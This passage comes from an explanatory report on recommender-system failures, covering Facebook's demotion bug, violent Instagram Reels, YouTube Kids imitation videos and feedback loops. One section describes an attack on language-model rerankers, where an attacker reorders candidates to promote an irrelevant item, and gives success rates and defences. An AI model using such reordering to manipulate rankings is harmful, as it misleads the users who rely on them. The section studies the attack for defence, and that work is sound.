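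The 30% figure applies only to the repeat offenders, as The Verge clarified on the day of publication. There is no public figure for nudity, violence or state media. Carpenter also asks how many posts the failure promoted and how many extra views they received, which nobody outside Meta can answer.

Neither the leaked report, as The Verge described it, nor Meta's statement explained how the bug worked. It could have been a demotion factor that defaulted to 1, a rule that ran in the wrong order, or code that skipped the demotion for some requests. The 30% rise in views doesn't identify the cause, because either a partial or a complete failure could have produced it. If the demotion normally cut an account's views from 200 to 100, a rise to 130 would mean that it failed about 30% of the time, but if it normally cut them only from 130 to 100, it could have failed completely. Facebook has never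 published how much its demotions reduce a post's distribution.

The two years in which the fault had no visible effects are a better clue. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some condition activates it, and something must have activated this one in October 2021. Facebook had been steadily adding new kinds of content to its demotions, so more of them may have come to rely on the faulty code. This is a guess, and a change by another team would also explain the timing. The AI Incident Database's *Facebook Internally Reported Failure of Ranking Algorithm* dates the incident from October 2021, when the effects appeared, and labels it unintentional.

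### Violent videos on Instagram, February 2025

On 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world saw graphic violence in Reels, the app's feed of short videos. One 19-year-old told CBS News that he saw a brutal fight, scrolled past it quickly, and then got one violent clip after another. A school counsellor in Utah said that fourth-graders were joking that day about what they had seen.

Meta apologised for the videos the next day. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* quotes its statement that it had fixed an error which caused some users to see content that "should not have been recommended". Meta did not say what the error was, so any account of the cause is inference.

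Many of the videos had a "sensitive content" label, so Instagram had identified at least those as graphic. Since Meta says its policy is not to recommend violent content, this points to a fault between the label and the decision to recommend, such as a filter that let videos through when it failed or a limit set wrongly. Detection failures alone probably don't explain the recommendations, although detection was also patchy. CBS News found an account that posted two similar videos of road accidents on the same day, and only one had a warning.

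Matthew Furman, who runs more than 40 pages of graphic videos, saw some of his posts from months earlier go viral that day. He estimated that he gained 200,000 followers. Since the videos were old, a wave of new uploads can't explain their spread. Furman's explanation was that "they changed their algorithm", but he had no inside knowledge. He also said that violent videos always get the most engagement. If that is right, a lost filter would be enough to make them spread, even if the ranker's weights stayed the same.

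CBS News noted that Meta had announced the month before that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme, but no evidence connects that decision to the error. It is also hard to say how unusual 26 February was, and some of what people saw that day may have been what the feed normally shows. Users told CBS News that Instagram had shown them unwanted violence both before and after that day. CBS News also identified more than 300 accounts that Instagram suggested to users even though Instagram had previously flagged the accounts' posts as sensitive.

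### X's missing data on mutual follows, July 2026

On 13 July 2026, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced "a small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals (accounts that follow each other). Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, quotes his explanation that "this data was missing from the algo". Bier said that friends had appeared less in the replies to people's posts as a result, and that the reply section felt more like a "battleground" full of strangers. Friends probably replied less because they saw fewer of the posts.

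According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code that X published in August adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts from mutuals, under certain conditions. In the first section's example, a friend's holiday photo scored 0.300 and a stranger's angry post about a politician scored 0.537. If the friend is a mutual and the photo qualifies, the photo's score becomes 0.5 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.600, and it moves ahead of the angry post. The boost depends on the predicted chance of a reply, so it does little for a friend's post that the viewer is unlikely to answer.

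It is much less clear that anything broke. Hutchinson infers that the data had fallen out of the code, and MediaPost's *X* (2026) calls the problem a "coding glitch", but Bier said neither. He did not explain how the data went missing, as Stevie Bonifield pointed out in a report quoted in Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they're fixing it)*. The data may have stopped arriving, or X may never have used them.

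X's release notes from May list both "mutual follow graphs" and "mutual follow scores" among the data that X fetches for each request, yet two months later Bier called such data missing. Perhaps the live system differed from the published one, or it fetched the data without using them in the score, or Bier meant another signal. According to the same notes, X had removed every hand-built feature and left its model to learn what matters from users' past actions. If so, the missing data could have been an unforeseen result of that deliberate simplification.

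There is little evidence about the effect on users. thezvi's *Twitter Thoughts For You* reports that the share of posts from followed accounts in the first 300 items of a feed rose from 27% to 37%, or by about 30 posts, around the time of the fix. The figures come from one person's feed and count all followed accounts, not only mutuals, and X may have changed other things as well. X had dealt with a similar problem before. LatestLY's *X 'For You' Algorithm Affected by 'Significant Bug'* reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, blamed a bug for showing users fewer posts from accounts they followed.

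### Why such faults stay hidden

Most software errors produce something visibly wrong, such as a blank page, but a ranking error still produces a ranking. Because every feed is personal, users have no correct version to compare it with. Violence in Reels was obvious, and users complained within a day, but they don't notice when a friend's post is missing. A false story in the News Feed also looks much the same whether Facebook's failure to demote it was accidental or deliberate.

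Intermittent faults are particularly hard to trace. Suppose a label service fails on one request in a thousand. At 45 million requests a day, that would produce 45,000 faulty feeds, but an engineer who loaded the feed 100 times would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one. X's reuse of scored posts could make such faults harder to trace, because a brief scoring fault could affect one viewer's feed for three minutes and disappear before anyone investigated.

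The metrics that operators watch most closely may not reveal the fault either. If the posts that escape a demotion are engaging, total engagement can rise while the fault lasts, and a rise seldom prompts an urgent investigation. At Facebook, a surge of misinformation first alerted the engineers, who then needed about five months to find and fix the cause.

Some of these faults leave traces. X's pipeline records each filter that returns an error and counts the posts kept and removed at each stage, so an engineer could notice that a safety filter had stopped removing anything, if somebody was monitoring the count. Outsiders cannot see these records. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, told The Verge that bugs in a system this large are inevitable and understandable, but asked on the public's behalf, "How would we even know?" People found out about Facebook's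 fault because someone leaked the report.

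## Noisy, unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

A ranker can mislead people even when every service is running and the code works as intended. It learns from records of what people did, so unreliable records make its predictions unreliable. A click may be an accident, and a seller may have paid for a five-star review. Neither triggers an error, because both are valid inputs with plausible values.

### Actions that do not reflect preferences

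People browse shops without intending to buy, and they abandon full baskets. In *RMBRec*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study recommenders that use such actions to predict purchases, and find that the value of this extra data varies greatly. In some datasets nearly every purchase follows a view or basket addition, while in others most purchases come without one. A model that relies heavily on views may therefore do well in one shop and badly in another.

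The remedy treats purchases as more reliable evidence than views and baskets. During training, it moves the model's representation of a user based on views and baskets closer to the one based on purchases. It also penalises the model for predicting one kind of action much better than another. The first correction applies only to the representation of the user, because a person's intent may differ between viewing a kettle and buying it, but the kettle is the same.

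Noise can also enter between two models. At Kuaishou, as the first section described, one model's predictions are the raw material for a second model's ranking. Huang and colleagues estimate how often errors in those predictions reverse the order of two videos:

**flip probability = Φ( −(z_A − z_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )**

Each z is the log-odds of a predicted probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)), and A is the video with the higher prediction. Each σ is the typical error on that scale, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

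Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of a like for video A and 8% for video B, with a typical error of 0.3 in log-odds for each. An error of that size could shift a true 10% to a prediction of about 8% or 13%. The formula gives a 28% chance that B is really the better video, compared with 4% if the typical error were 0.1.

Kuaishou cannot observe the errors directly, so Huang and colleagues group videos with similar predictions and compare each group's average prediction with how often users acted. They then correct the second model's training pair by pair. For a pair with a 28% flip probability, they weight the observed order by 1.64 and the reverse order by −0.64. Averaged over many pairs, the effect of the wrong ones cancels out. They also add simulated errors to the model's inputs and train it to keep its ranking stable.

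They tested the method for seven days on live traffic, with 5.1% of users in each experimental group. Added to one of Kuaishou's two ranking systems, it raised comments by 1.39%, follows by 1.20% and time in the app by 0.12%. The gains on the other system were mostly smaller, with follows up 0.46% and comments up 0.18%. The correction requires more computation during training but doesn't increase the time needed to serve a feed. These engagement gains are weak evidence that people preferred what they saw.

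The offline tests are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues added random errors to the predictions and measured how well the ranking kept its order. For likes, the score rose from 0.6622 to 0.6725, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance. But the added errors had the bell-curve shape that the method assumes, and the reference order came from Kuaishou's own predictions, which already contained errors.

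Researchers often test how a recommender handles noise by adding false interactions to a real dataset, perhaps 10% at first and 50% at the end, and recording how quickly accuracy falls. The false items are easy to pick at random, but people can only mis-tap what is on the screen, so real accidental clicks gather on items near the top of the feed and on misleading thumbnails. A method that removes random clicks may leave these in place, because they look like ordinary popularity.

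Recommenders designed to remove noise aren't necessarily more reliable. In training, diffusion models gradually add noise to a record, such as a person's viewing history, and learn to remove it. *Eval4DiRec* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test framework for 14 of these models across five kinds of recommendation, including tests with poor data, because published results were hard to compare. It cites a study of nine such algorithms in which Benigni and colleagues could fully reproduce only a minority of the original results. Well-tuned simpler methods often did better.

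### New users and new items

A ranker with little data has trouble distinguishing a good item from a lucky one. For example, if a new video has one like from two views and an older one has 400 likes from 1,000, the raw rates are 50% and 40%, but two views are too few to show that the new video is better. A common correction adds some imaginary typical views to each count. With 100 extra views at a typical like rate of 10%, the rates become 10.8% and 37.3%. The older video now ranks higher, as it should on this evidence. However, an excellent new video also starts near 10.8% and needs many more views to move up, which it may not get from such a low rank.

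This shortage of data, called the cold-start problem, is normal in large shops. Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, used a film dataset with about 365 ratings per film and an Amazon book dataset with fewer than seven per book. On the book data, the first 100 candidates from a standard retrieval model included only 1.3% of the books that people went on to choose, and no later stage could have recovered the rest.

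New users present a similar difficulty. Yanagi, Ikeda and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection* that most people rate very few items, which makes it practically impossible to estimate from one person's ratings how that person's opinions of different items vary together. The researchers instead estimate this from everybody's ratings, allow for error in the estimate, and choose the list with the best result in the worst plausible case.

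Suppose a new user has watched one thriller. The system could recommend two more thrillers, each with a predicted rating of 4.5, or one thriller and a comedy with a predicted rating of 4.2. The two thrillers have the higher total, 9.0 against 8.7. But if the user would really give each thriller 2.5, that list falls to 5.0, while the mixed list falls only to 6.7. If instead the comedy's predicted rating is 2 points too high, the mixed list also totals 6.7. A system that picks the list with the highest worst-case total would therefore recommend the mixed list.

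On three public rating datasets, Yanagi and colleagues' method produced more varied lists than earlier methods at the same accuracy. It takes a few seconds per user, which is fast enough for a shop's weekly email but too slow for a feed that must load while someone waits.

### Changes in taste and content

Even plentiful data go out of date. Suppose someone watched 200 football clips during a season that ended six months ago, and this week watched ten clips about getting a baby to sleep. A model that counts every view equally would still recommend mostly football. If each view instead loses half its weight every 30 days, the football clips count for about three views and the baby clips for nearly ten.

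Forgetting old behavior this quickly causes a different error. The parent may still like football when the new season starts, but by then the old views have almost no weight. A short burst of gift shopping can also displace years of steadier interests. *Eval4DiRec* mentions a diffusion recommender whose extension weights past actions by time, but no single rate of forgetting suits both a passing interest and a lasting one. The system also causes some apparent changes in taste, since people can only click on what it shows them.

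The items being ranked also change. In a transcript published by Brookings (2026), a researcher says her lab asks parents of toddlers for links to the YouTube videos their children watched, then rates the videos' quality. The lab had long seen rather empty computer-generated cartoons, but some of the newer ones were nonsensical. A ranker trained on older cartoons may have learned to associate a nursery rhyme in the title and animals on the screen with suitable videos. That pattern could have been reliable when studios made most such videos, but it becomes unreliable once anyone can generate hundreds of them.

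Frequent retraining is the usual response to such distribution shifts, but it also makes a system easier to manipulate. A ranker that updates every hour can adapt to both breaking news and a burst of fake clicks within the hour.

### The order of the candidates

Some systems now use a language model for the last stage of ranking. The operator puts the user's history and all the candidates into a single prompt, and the model ranks the candidates together, which researchers call listwise reranking. This lets the model compare the candidates, but the prompt has to list them in some order, and that order shouldn't affect the ranking.

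The order of candidates in a prompt affects how a language model ranks them, for reasons that *Ranked by Position* sets out. Most language models process text from start to end, and at each word they can use only the words before it. The model therefore processes the first candidate without any of the others and the last one after all of them. It also encodes the position of every word, so moving a description slightly changes the calculations. When Zhang, Cheng and Chen moved an irrelevant film through all 25 positions in the prompt, its average rank in the output varied by about three places. It ranked highest when it appeared fairly early in the prompt's list, but not first.

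Lyu and Xia (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*, measured the effect of item order on two commercial services, TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions. Both take a list of options and return a probability for each. Lyu and Xia used film and television reviews by 954 Amazon customers. For each customer, they combined the item the customer actually reviewed next with 19 others that a conventional recommender had ranked highly. They submitted the same 20 items in three orders and compared the results in pairs.

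Changing the input order moved the right item into or out of the top ten in 26.8% of comparisons for Jev and 34.9% for Decisions. Repeating a request in the same order gave stable results, so randomness in the services did not cause these changes. For scale, two random rankings of 20 items would disagree about whether the right item was in the top ten in 50% of comparisons.

Average ranking quality, measured by NDCG, did not differ significantly between the orders. Some people's results improved while others' got worse, and the changes cancelled out.

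With 200 candidates, the share of changes fell to 4.8% for Jev and 7.5% for Decisions because the right item now rarely reached the top ten in any order, not because the rankings were more stable. Even random rankings would disagree in only 9.5% of comparisons. Among people for whom at least one order put the right item in the top ten, the scores changed about as much as before.

How much this matters depends on the other items. Lyu and Xia chose strong competitors, and a customer may be equally happy with either of two similar films. It would matter more if the item that dropped out were a safety notice or a small seller's only product.

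*Ranked by Position*, from July 2026, examines how an attacker could exploit the same weakness. The attacker can't alter any item but can choose the order of the candidates, as a client of a shared ranking service might. The attacker tries up to 50 random orders and keeps the one that ranks a chosen irrelevant item highest. The study counts the irrelevant items that normally rank outside the top five but reach it in at least one order. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this happened to 12% of items in the film data.

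Larger models were not consistently safer in the study, which compared versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Across these sizes, the attack succeeded for 10% to 14% of films, 23% to 39% of fashion items and 43% to 57% of books. The type of data mattered much more than the size of the model, possibly because models rely more on position when they have little other evidence. The finding may not apply to the leading commercial models, which are much larger than those tested.

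The figures also depend on how many orders the attacker tries. In the film data, a single random order succeeded for only 2.3% of items. An outsider cannot directly make the attack if the operator assembles the candidates itself and hides their order, but the accidental changes that Lyu and Xia found would still affect users.

### Deliberate manipulation

Most manipulation is less technical. The fake accounts described earlier can push down a rival as well as promote an item. In their survey of robustness, Zhang and colleagues also describe attackers who alter an item's information to make it look more relevant or popular than it is. Attackers usually can't change what genuine users did in the past, which limits both methods.

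Fake activity has the most effect where genuine activity is scarce, so the cold-start problem is also a security problem. If ten fake accounts give five stars to a product with 20 ratings that average 3.0, the average rises to 3.67. If the product had 2,000 ratings with the same average, the average would rise only to 3.01.

Manipulating recommendation systems can be profitable. The survey cites a 2018 New York Times report on businesses that sold fake YouTube views, and a BBC report from the same year that false reviews could affect £23 billion of spending by British customers. Politics is another motive. In 2021 The Guardian reported that Facebook employees had found more than 30 cases of political manipulation on the platform, involving 25 countries.

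### Defences and their costs

The first defence is to detect fake accounts and remove them or reduce their influence. One measure in the survey averages how far an account's ratings differ from other people's, after dividing each difference by the number of ratings the item has. Giving five stars to a film with ten ratings and an average of 2.0 adds 0.3 to the total before averaging. The same rating for a film with 1,000 ratings and the same average adds 0.003. The measure gives more weight to obscure items because fake ratings do the most damage there, but an honest person who loves obscure films that others dislike also gets a high score.

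Denoising works on single actions instead of whole accounts. As Huang and colleagues describe, many methods give less weight to interactions that the model predicts badly. These can be accidental clicks, but they can also be signs of a new interest, such as a football fan watching an opera for the first time. A system that discounts too many of them will be slow to learn that someone's tastes are wider than they seemed.

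Adversarial training prepares a model for disturbances by including them in training. At each step, the software looks for the small disturbance that would do the most harm and adjusts the model to withstand it:

**choose θ to minimise the largest L(θ, δ), over all δ no larger than ε**

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the disturbance, ε for its maximum size and L for the model's error. Searching for the worst disturbance slows every training step. Choosing ε is also difficult, because some users' recommendations are more easily upset than others. A single value may worsen recommendations for users at little risk, or give vulnerable users too little protection.

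Unlike these methods, a certified bound gives a limited guarantee even against attacks that its designers did not foresee. One way to get such a bound is to divide the other users at random into 101 groups, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote on what to recommend. A fake account belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If item A beats item B by 70 votes to 31, then 19 fake accounts can't reverse the result, because A would still win by 51 to 50, but 20 might. In exchange for this guarantee, the operator has to run 101 models, each trained on about 1% of the data. The guarantee also covers only fake accounts, so it doesn't protect against a disguised video.

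*Ranked by Position* gives unusually clear figures for how much ranking quality is lost by protecting against reordering. In the table, quality is NDCG for the top ten, and "promoted" is the share of irrelevant items that the attacker could move into the top five.

| Method | Films: quality | Films: promoted | Books: quality | Books: promoted | Fashion: quality | Fashion: promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
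| No defence | 0.829 | 12.0% | 0.618 | 48.0% | 0.449 | 29.7% |
| Penalty for changing with the order | 0.777 | 0.7% | 0.552 | 6.7% | 0.424 | 4.7% |
| Model built to ignore the order | 0.784 | 0% | 0.510 | 0% | 0.424 | 0.3% |

The model built to ignore order gives all candidates the same position numbers and restricts how they can influence each other. This removes almost all of the exposure but lowers ranking quality by 17% on books. Scoring each item separately, as X's code does with posts, also removes the problem, with a ranking quality of 0.763 on the film data.

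Simpler measures failed, including training on shuffled lists, which left the attack's success rate on films at 11.7%. Zhang, Cheng and Chen also tried five ways of telling the model to ignore the order, including a set of rules and a request to reason step by step, but the success rate stayed between 12% and 13%. A different type of model, which processes the list in both directions, had higher quality (0.876) and less exposure (5.7%). Protection may therefore not always reduce quality, although that model differed from the others in several respects.

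An operator can also run the model on several orders and average the results, but every extra order is another request. In Lyu and Xia's tests, the most accurate model, GPT-6-Sol, took between 1.3 and 1.6 seconds to rank 20 items and more than six seconds to rank 200. Jev took about 0.15 seconds to rank 20, which makes averaging more practical. An operator can at least check easily for a problem by shuffling the items and seeing how much the ranking changes. Across 24 combinations of model and dataset, the rankings that changed most under ordinary shuffling were also the easiest to attack, with a correlation of −0.97 between stability and the attack's success.

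### Disguised videos on YouTube Kids

Unsuitable videos got past both a filter and a recommender for years on YouTube Kids, Google's video app for children. The AI Incident Database's *Google’s YouTube Kids App Presents Inappropriate Content* dates the incident from May 2015 and collects 14 reports from then until 2018. A petition in the first year complained of profanity, sexually explicit material and references to drugs. In 2016 the Today programme reported a video of Mickey Mouse with a gun, and in 2017 the BBC found thousands of YouTube videos that looked like popular cartoons but had disturbing content.

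*AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026) describes videos disguised with familiar characters, such as Elsa from *Frozen* and Peppa Pig, and tags such as "education" and "fun". Some of them contained graphic violence or sexual themes.

Algorithms filtered every video before it appeared in the app. Human moderators reviewed a video only if volunteers had flagged it on the main YouTube site, or if software had recognised a children's character in questionable material. A disguised video that nobody had flagged could therefore reach children without any employee watching it.

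The recommender then spread videos that the filter had missed. Many of the views came from the "recommended" and "up next" lists, which YouTube's algorithms filled based on what the child was watching. If the child did nothing, the next video started automatically. YouTube has not published how it weighed the signals used to fill these lists, but an imitation with the same characters and tags as a real episode would probably have scored as a good match.

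Two safeguards offer much less protection than they seem to if the same disguise works on both. Suppose a filter misses 1% of bad videos and a second check misses 10%. If their errors are unrelated, 1,000 out of a million bad videos get through both. But if both rely on the same titles, tags and characters, nearly all of the 10,000 that got past the filter may get past the second check too.

YouTube described its response in November 2017 in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families* (Wright, 2017). It reported that it had closed more than 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos. It had also withdrawn advertising from 3 million videos since June, and then from another 500,000. It restricted videos with family characters and adult themes to logged-in users over 18, and used machine learning to find suspicious videos for human review. Rachel Franz of the children's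 advocacy group Fairplay later put the total at 150,000 videos and several hundred channels, perhaps counting over a longer period.

Not every such video was an attack. Wright, then a YouTube vice president, pointed out that many mainstream cartoons are for adults, and that an adult in a character costume might be at a comics convention. The same video could be acceptable on the main site and harmful in the children's app, so filtering had to account for the intended audience as well as the pictures.

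The problem continued despite these measures. In 2018 reporters found a burning aeroplane from a *Paw Patrol* cartoon in the app, and Business Insider found that the app had suggested conspiracy videos to children. YouTube apologised and introduced more parental controls. These helped parents who knew about them, but they also moved some of the filtering from YouTube to parents, who had less information.

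### AI-generated children's videos in 2026

By January 2026, YouTube was describing the app as a "walled garden" with a curated library (*A decade of building for teens and families*, 2026). The following month, The New York Times published an investigation of a new kind of children's video, generated by AI, which The Star carried as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026). In one example, a version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg.

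The reporters watched videos from popular children's channels, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts, YouTube's short videos, for 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos by eye and used an AI detector as a further check. In one session, which began with a CoComelon song, more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated pictures. That figure is not an average across sessions, and a toddler may be shown different videos after weeks of use.

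Most of the evidence concerns the main YouTube site. Gioino writes that the investigation found such videos throughout YouTube Kids, but the article describes an investigation focused on Shorts and gives only three examples from the children's app, all videos that YouTube removed. A YouTube spokesperson told Gioino that the app limits AI-generated content to a small set of high-quality channels. The three examples show that this limit did not always work, but not how often children came across such videos in the app.

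Unlike the 2017 videos, many of these are bizarre rather than violent, and their makers often present them as educational. One creator, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan, told the Times that children's television also relies heavily on visual effects. That is a fair point, but the paediatrician Jenny Radesky objected more to the videos' meaninglessness, calling them "just attention capture". A filter that looks for weapons or nudity won't flag a meaningless alphabet song, and a ranker that learns from watch time may treat a toddler's transfixed viewing as a sign of satisfaction.

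In April more than 200 organisations and experts signed a letter organised by Fairplay that asked YouTube to ban AI-generated videos from YouTube Kids and stop recommending them to anyone under 18. Fairplay estimated that the leading channels for such videos earned more than $4.25 million a year. YouTube had already acted on five channels that the Times sent it, barring them from earning advertising money and from appearing on YouTube Kids. Franz objected that the company was acting mainly on channels that reached the press.

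In May, YouTube began automatically labelling realistic AI-generated videos that their makers had not declared. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the disclosure for animated videos appears only in the expanded description, which young children are unlikely to read. A label alone also doesn't affect how YouTube recommends a video, so even when YouTube knows that a cartoon is AI-generated, its ranker may not use that information.

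Removing channels is more forceful but less precise. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and is testing viewer surveys to identify AI slop. People who make their own videos but never show their faces complain that the crackdown penalises them too. The honest fan of obscure films presents the same difficulty, but here a false alarm can cost someone their income.

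New channels also appear faster than YouTube can deal with them, according to Tubefilter (2026). It is therefore worth targeting the financial incentive as well as the videos. TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026) reports that YouTube clarified in July that channels which mass-produce repetitive, low-quality or emotionally manipulative videos cannot earn advertising money. The rule should make starting such channels less attractive, but it does not by itself lower a video's place in a child's feed.

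## Feedback between what is shown and what is learned

Genuine clicks on honest items can mislead a ranker too, because people can react only to what it shows them. The server logs each click or scroll past, engineers train the next model on the log, and that model determines what people see next. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, describe the data from this feedback loop as confounded. The log reflects both what people like and what an earlier system showed them, and the clicks alone aren't enough to separate the two.

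Position bias is people's tendency to click an item because of its place in the list rather than its quality. In their simulations, Chaney and colleagues multiplied an item's appeal by n^−0.8, where n is its rank. This factor roughly matches observed click rates. An item in second place then has 57% of the appeal it would have in first place, and an item in tenth place has 16%. Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to give popular items more exposure than people's preferences justify.

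### How a small lead grows

Position bias can create popularity bias between items of equal quality. Suppose A and B are equally good, and A has 6 clicks while B has 4. That lead means little, since ten clicks divided at random between two equal items produce a split of 6 to 4 or wider about 75% of the time. But the ranker sorts by clicks, so it puts A first, where viewers click it 30% of the time, and B second, where they click it 10% of the time.

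After 100 views, A has gained 30 clicks and B has gained 10, for totals of 36 and 14. A's share of the clicks has risen from 60% to 72%, and a model trained on these totals would predict a clear preference for A. If the order never changes, the share levels off at 75%, because first place gets three of every four new clicks. If the feed showed only the leader, the totals after 100 views would be 36 and 4, and A's share would continue towards 100%.

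The mistake in this example is treating clicks as a measure of quality. The clicks themselves are real, and nobody has tampered with the data. A recommender researcher might call this a robustness problem, since the training data misrepresent what people want. But the loop can start with ordinary input, so robustness would not be its main category under the test in the second section.

### Two corrections and their costs

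One remedy is random exploration, in which the server sometimes orders the items at random instead of by score. If it did so for all 100 views, A and B would each appear first in about 50 views and second in about 50, and each would gain about 15 + 5 = 20 clicks.

The other remedy leaves the order unchanged and gives more weight to clicks on items that viewers were less likely to notice. Suppose viewers always notice the item in first place but notice the one in second place only a third of the time. A click in second place should then count three times, so B's 10 new clicks count as 30.

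| Method | A after 100 views | B after 100 views | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by clicks | 36 | 14 | 72% |
| Random order for every view | 26 | 24 | 52% |
| Second-place clicks count three times | 36 | 34 | 51% |

Exploration loses no clicks here only because the items are equally good. Suppose B is half as appealing, so that viewers click it 15% of the time in first place and 5% in second. The correct order gets 35 clicks per 100 views and the reverse order gets 25. If the operator randomises a fifth of all views, a tenth of them have the wrong order, and the total falls from 35 to 34. That loss is small when both items are decent, but in a catalogue of billions a randomly chosen item is usually a poor match, and the system may know little about whether it is safe.

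Weighting spares users the bad recommendations, but it makes the data noisier. Multiplying B's clicks by three also multiplies their random variation by three. If viewers noticed an item only once in 50 showings, a single accidental tap on it would count as 50 clicks. The engineer must also know how often people notice each place. With a weight of 2 instead of 3, B would get credit for only 20 new clicks and A would keep an undeserved lead. Weighting cannot help an item that the system never showed, because it has no clicks to multiply, so operators who use weights still need at least a little exploration.

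### What simulations find

Outsiders can rarely experiment on a live recommender for months, so much of the research uses simulated users. Chaney and colleagues created communities of 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items in each round. They compared four ordinary methods, including ranking by popularity and collaborative filtering, with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew every user's true tastes. They measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed.

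When each method was trained only once, users became slightly more alike and then drifted back. When the methods were retrained every round on data they had helped to produce, all four ordinary methods made users more alike than the ideal system did, without making them better off. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to their neighbours'. In a preliminary test, weighting reduced the similarity and increased the benefit to users.

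The study also found that data collected under one recommender favour similar recommenders in later tests, because the options people saw were mostly that recommender's suggestions. An engineer who compares a new model with the old one on the old model's logs is therefore likely to underrate the new one.

Tastes could not change in these simulations, only behaviour. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, made the opposite assumption, that each showing changes the user's interest in the item:

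**new interest = old interest + δ after a click, or − δ after no click**

A user with an interest of 0 has a 50% chance of clicking, and the chance rises with interest along an S-shaped curve. With δ at 0.01, someone who starts with an interest of 1 has a 73% chance of clicking at first, so their interest rises more often than it falls. After 100 showings, the chance is about 83%. For someone who starts at −1, the chance falls from 27% to about 17% over the same number of showings. Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they can drift without limit from where they began, and prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions when a user is shown the same item repeatedly.

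They use this model to separate two terms that people often confuse. An echo chamber is the strengthening or weakening of a user's interest through repeated exposure. A filter bubble is the system's narrow selection of what to show. In their simulation, better predictions drove the user's interests to extremes faster. A recommender that knew those interests exactly did so faster than methods that had to learn them by trial and error, and random recommendations were slowest.

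In this model, exploration through random noise in the scores usually slows the drift, but it can also speed it up by helping the system find the items to which the user responds most strongly. A steady supply of new items, with a limit on how often one person sees each of them, is a more reliable remedy, but it works only if the interest concerns a particular item. A feed can still strengthen an interest in extreme diets by showing a different video about them each time. The theory also leaves out boredom, which stops many real interests from growing for ever.

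In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran a newer simulation, starting from the real purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years and varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item sells equally and approaches 1 if a few items account for all the sales.

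On the Amazon data, one recommender raised the coefficient from 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. In an example from the same model, purchases of coffee rose 36% as adoption increased from 20% to 80%, while purchases of an electrical outlet fell 86%. The Last.fm data showed much less change. A simple method that recommends items similar to those a user already has, much like the "bought together" list in the first section, even moved some listening towards obscure artists. The degree of popularity bias therefore depends on the method and the catalogue.

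At the end of the two years, individual users who relied more on recommendations had more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm. Over time, however, each user's consumption became less varied at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in variety is an illusion. But the rates they tested included zero, where users ignored the recommender, so the recommender can't be the whole cause of the decline. When the simulated users chose on their own, they drew 40% of the items they considered from their past favourites and another 40% from what was popular, which would narrow their consumption even without recommendations.

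### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Between 29 April and 6 May 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, tried to reduce late-night use with short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores in the feeds of a randomly chosen 10% of users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had the normal ranking.

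Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group with the bonus, and overall use rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender having underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it collected little evidence that could correct its estimate. The reminders provided exploration that the system would not have done by itself. Users watched the celebrities, the recommender learned from this, and celebrity entertainment took a larger share of their later feeds.

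The platform assigned users at random, so there is little doubt that the campaign caused the increase. The explanation is less certain because the researchers inferred it from usage records and did not observe the model's internal updates, but the numbers make it plausible. About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, and the bonus stopped for each user after one reminder appeared. If the extra 16% of users accounted for the whole rise in overall use, each would have spent roughly 14 more minutes a day in the app. A single clip of under 30 seconds is unlikely to cause that directly, but a lasting change in the feed might.

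This loop corrected an error in the ranker's estimate of what people would watch, and the better-matched recommendations defeated the purpose of the campaign. Exploration can thus repair a biased estimate of engagement and still leave users worse off. The case also suggests that operators should keep measuring the effects of a safety campaign after it ends, because the reactions to it become training data.

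### Testing a feed with invented users

The same loop can narrow one person's feed to a single subject. To see how quickly this happens, auditors create test accounts, often called sock puppets. They give each account an age, a location and a scripted series of searches or views, then record what the platform recommends. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter, notes that this method lets auditors see what the system does by default, because a real person's activity doesn't obscure the results. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) explains that audits with real people are hard to run on a large scale, and that an auditor can't give the same person two different histories and compare the results.

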